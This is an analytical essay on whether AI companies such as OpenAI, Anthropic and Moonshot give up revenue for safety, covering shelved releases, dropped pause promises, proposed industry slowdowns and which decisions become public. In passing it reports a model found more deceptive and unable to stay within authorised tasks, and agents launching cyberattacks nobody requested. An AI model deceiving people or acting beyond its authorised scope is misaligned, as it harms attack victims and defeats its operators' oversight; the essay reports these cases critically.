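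According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release, because the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up about a month of sales of an improved model but kept selling the old one.

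Most profit maximisers would have done the same, since a business doesn't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had a recent embarrassment to avoid repeating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes what he calls the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" (Hugging Face is an AI company), in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate could have released GPT-6.1 Astra unless the foundation's safety committee had stopped them.

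The Chinese company Moonshot made a smaller sacrifice with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The Next Web reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the new model was still much better at hacking. A profit maximiser could easily have accepted the lower score to avoid blame for an attack. This is also the only one of these decisions that outsiders could reverse, because Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

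### Decisions that favoured revenue

When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and the board took him back.

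OpenAI's directors gave up their authority. They could legally have refused to reinstate Altman, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no staff. A profit maximiser would certainly have reinstated him. It's less clear that the board was choosing between safety and money, because its public complaint was about honesty, and staff may have believed that a collapse would hurt the mission as well as their savings. The theory that motivated staff protect a mission explains little here, since the staff's threat to leave defeated the board that was set up to guard the mission.

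In January 2026 OpenAI announced personalised advertising in ChatGPT. Abiri points out that in 2024 Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. Abiri treats the change as a broken principle, though calling ads a last resort did not rule them out. OpenAI gave up some of its users' trust to earn income from those who don't pay.

A profit maximiser would show advertising to free users if it earned more from the advertising than it lost from users leaving. A company that wanted everyone to have AI might do the same, because advertising can pay for more free use. If a free user costs $2 a month to serve and brings in $3 from advertising, a company that used to limit free use to control its losses can afford to offer more. OpenAI could reverse its decision to show advertising at any time, though this will get harder as it comes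 to rely on the income. The rule that its directors consider only the mission applies to safety and security, so they could probably treat advertising as an ordinary commercial matter.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is harder to defend as a benefit to customers. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it intends to manage danger as its models improve. It used to include a promise to pause development when safety measures were inadequate, even if nobody else paused. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed the promise in February. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

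No money changed hands, but Anthropic gave up some credibility and gained the freedom to continue when the old policy would have required it to stop. The value of that freedom depends on how close Anthropic was to a pause. It had its first Mythos-class models in the same month as the policy change. This may be a coincidence, but a profit maximiser would keep such a promise while it attracted staff and drop it shortly before it became expensive. In the race models, a company that cared only about avoiding catastrophe might also drop the promise if it thought that pausing alone would hand the lead to a reckless rival. Outsiders could not enforce the promise, and no law prevents Anthropic from restoring it.

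### Promises that depend on rivals

Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
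- Democratic governments seek similar agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time to make their models safe "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

A company's promise to slow down only if its rivals do costs it little when they are unlikely to agree. Suppose slowing down alone would cost the company $10 billion, while slowing down along with everyone else would cost it $1 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the others join in, the conditional promise has an expected cost of $100 million.

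The companies' response was encouraging. Altman agreed to let evaluators into OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since issued an accord that favours outside evaluators and agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

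The conditions also have reasons unrelated to profit. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support. He also did not want a slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the call for a slowdown came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. A general slowdown would help whoever is ahead stay ahead. But Anthropic's lead was not secure that autumn. Mowshowitz writes that it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, which weakens the suggestion that Amodei wanted to preserve its lead. Still, a company that had started to slip might also want its rivals to slow down, so the timing doesn't establish his motive.

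The prospectus came six weeks after the essay and kept the same condition. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use its models to build better ones. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

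Amodei made a stronger promise on the day of the listing, 19 November. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". This promise did not depend on what rivals did, but it left Anthropic to decide when it was confident.

### The charge that Anthropic is unsafe, and its reply

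The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that began "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of using its reputation for caution to win over investors, staff and the public while racing towards recursive self-improvement. It cited the withdrawn promise to pause, and alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, as well as people with reasons to dislike Anthropic's success, such as a co-founder of xAI, and people who want AI to advance faster.

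Amodei had already answered most of these points in October, when the safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a similar list. Amodei wrote that the costly things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year, including the Mythos delay, the biological filters, the Pentagon dispute and the lost Chinese business, far outweighed Calvin's examples. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a letter to Congress that had blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration. His account contradicts the later charge about legislation, as he said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a California safety law, than the state passed. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different bills or drafts.

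He also rejected the idea that success and safety were opposed, arguing that a careful company can raise standards across the industry and has far more influence if it is at the frontier. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described how this works. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but he is also admitting that the practices help Anthropic recruit.

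In the same essay, dated 30 November, Amodei announced several steps that did not depend on rivals acting first. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, about 2% of all employees but a larger share of the teams that build new models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models.

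If the next model would add $20 billion a year to profit until rivals caught up, losing six weeks of that period would cost $2.3 billion. The true figure could be much lower, because Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve customers. A profit maximiser would also want to protect its weights from theft before training a more valuable model. Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new dates, and that its commercial models came out in September and November as usual.

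The share price does not help measure the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. Investors also already knew about the delay, which Anthropic had mentioned in its October prospectus as a risk to its profits.

Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable during the 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. On what he considers an optimistic assumption, six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous AI, so the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total. The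 two waiting periods show roughly how much delay Anthropic is prepared to accept alone and how much it would accept if its rivals had to wait as well.

### Two readings of the record

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gave the cynical reading in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening people to win rules that would favour it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged instead that the company's leaders were sincere. The table shows how each reading explains the decisions by Anthropic and other companies.

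| Decision | Mission as a real constraint | Mission as good business | Which reading it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | It risked billions to keep two limits | It kept its staff and reputation, and hoped to win in court | Good business |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | It gave up part of its lead so that others could fix their software | It avoided blame and impressed large partners | Good business, slightly |
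| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety tests outranked the release date | The model was a poor product | Neither |
| Moonshot limits Kimi's hacking skills | It accepted a weaker model to prevent misuse | The loss was small and the publicity good | Neither |
| OpenAI takes Altman back | The mission needed the company to survive | Staff and investors protected their shares | Real constraint |
| OpenAI introduces advertising | Advertising pays for wider access | Free users start to bring in money | Real constraint, slightly |
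| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | A lone pause would help reckless rivals | The promise had become expensive | Real constraint |
| Anthropic ties most of its slowdown to rivals | Only a joint slowdown makes the world safer | A joint slowdown protects its position | Real constraint, slightly |

The Pentagon case is the hardest to explain as good business. If Anthropic's talk of danger was a scheme to win the government's favour, it had failed badly by February 2026, when the administration was threatening to blacklist the company. The possible loss was large by the standards of the time, and Amodei could have avoided it by signing. Anyone who explains his decision as a business one has to argue that he misjudged the government, which is possible but can't be tested.

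Of these cases, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is the hardest to explain if the mission is a real constraint. A constraint matters most when keeping to it would be expensive, and Anthropic removed this one as its models were becoming dangerous enough to be worth holding back. It still held back Mythos, which is some evidence that the company felt bound by something. But a company that decides case by case whether to be careful gives the public less assurance than one that has committed in advance.

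Anthropic did both of these things in the same month, so neither reading easily fits every case. Either can explain the exceptions if stretched. Amodei's argument that safety needs a company at the frontier can justify almost any decision to earn more money, and a profit maximiser that plans far enough ahead can justify almost any act of caution as good for its reputation. A firm that gives some weight to the public, but not enough to accept losing the race, would also produce a record much like this one. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

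Every sacrifice in the table was also temporary, small compared with the company's growth, or both. None of them shows what a company would do if caution meant permanently giving up a third of its value.

### Which decisions become public

Companies usually announce when they give up profit for their mission, but they seldom announce that they considered doing so and decided against it. Suppose profit and mission conflict in 100 of a company's decisions, and it sides with the mission in 20. If it publicises 15 of those, and reporters and leakers uncover 10 of the other 80, the public sees 25 decisions, of which 60% favour the mission, although the true figure is 20%.

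One choice Anthropic did not announce was to draft a federal AI bill. Its staff had shared the text with a few congressional offices, and the public learned of it only after somebody leaked a version to the press. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team, who replied that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that Anthropic would revise the provisions on state law. Amodei's list of costly decisions and Calvin's list of bad ones share a weakness, because each man chose examples that supported his case.

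Some sacrifices also stay secret. The public learned of the delay to the first Claude only because Amodei chose to talk about it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they hide more sacrifices than decisions to put profit first, but they have much more reason to reveal the sacrifices.

Publicity from safety warnings can itself be profitable. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the Associated Press quoted analysts and former government evaluators who thought the warnings helped the companies shape regulation and appeal to investors before their listings. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had recently paused training its most advanced models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for years. It did so when regulation was less popular and the company was not about to sell shares.

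Outside evaluators could reduce the problem, because they might see decisions that a company does not announce. A list of every model that failed a safety test, and what managers did next, would be far better evidence than either side's examples. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.
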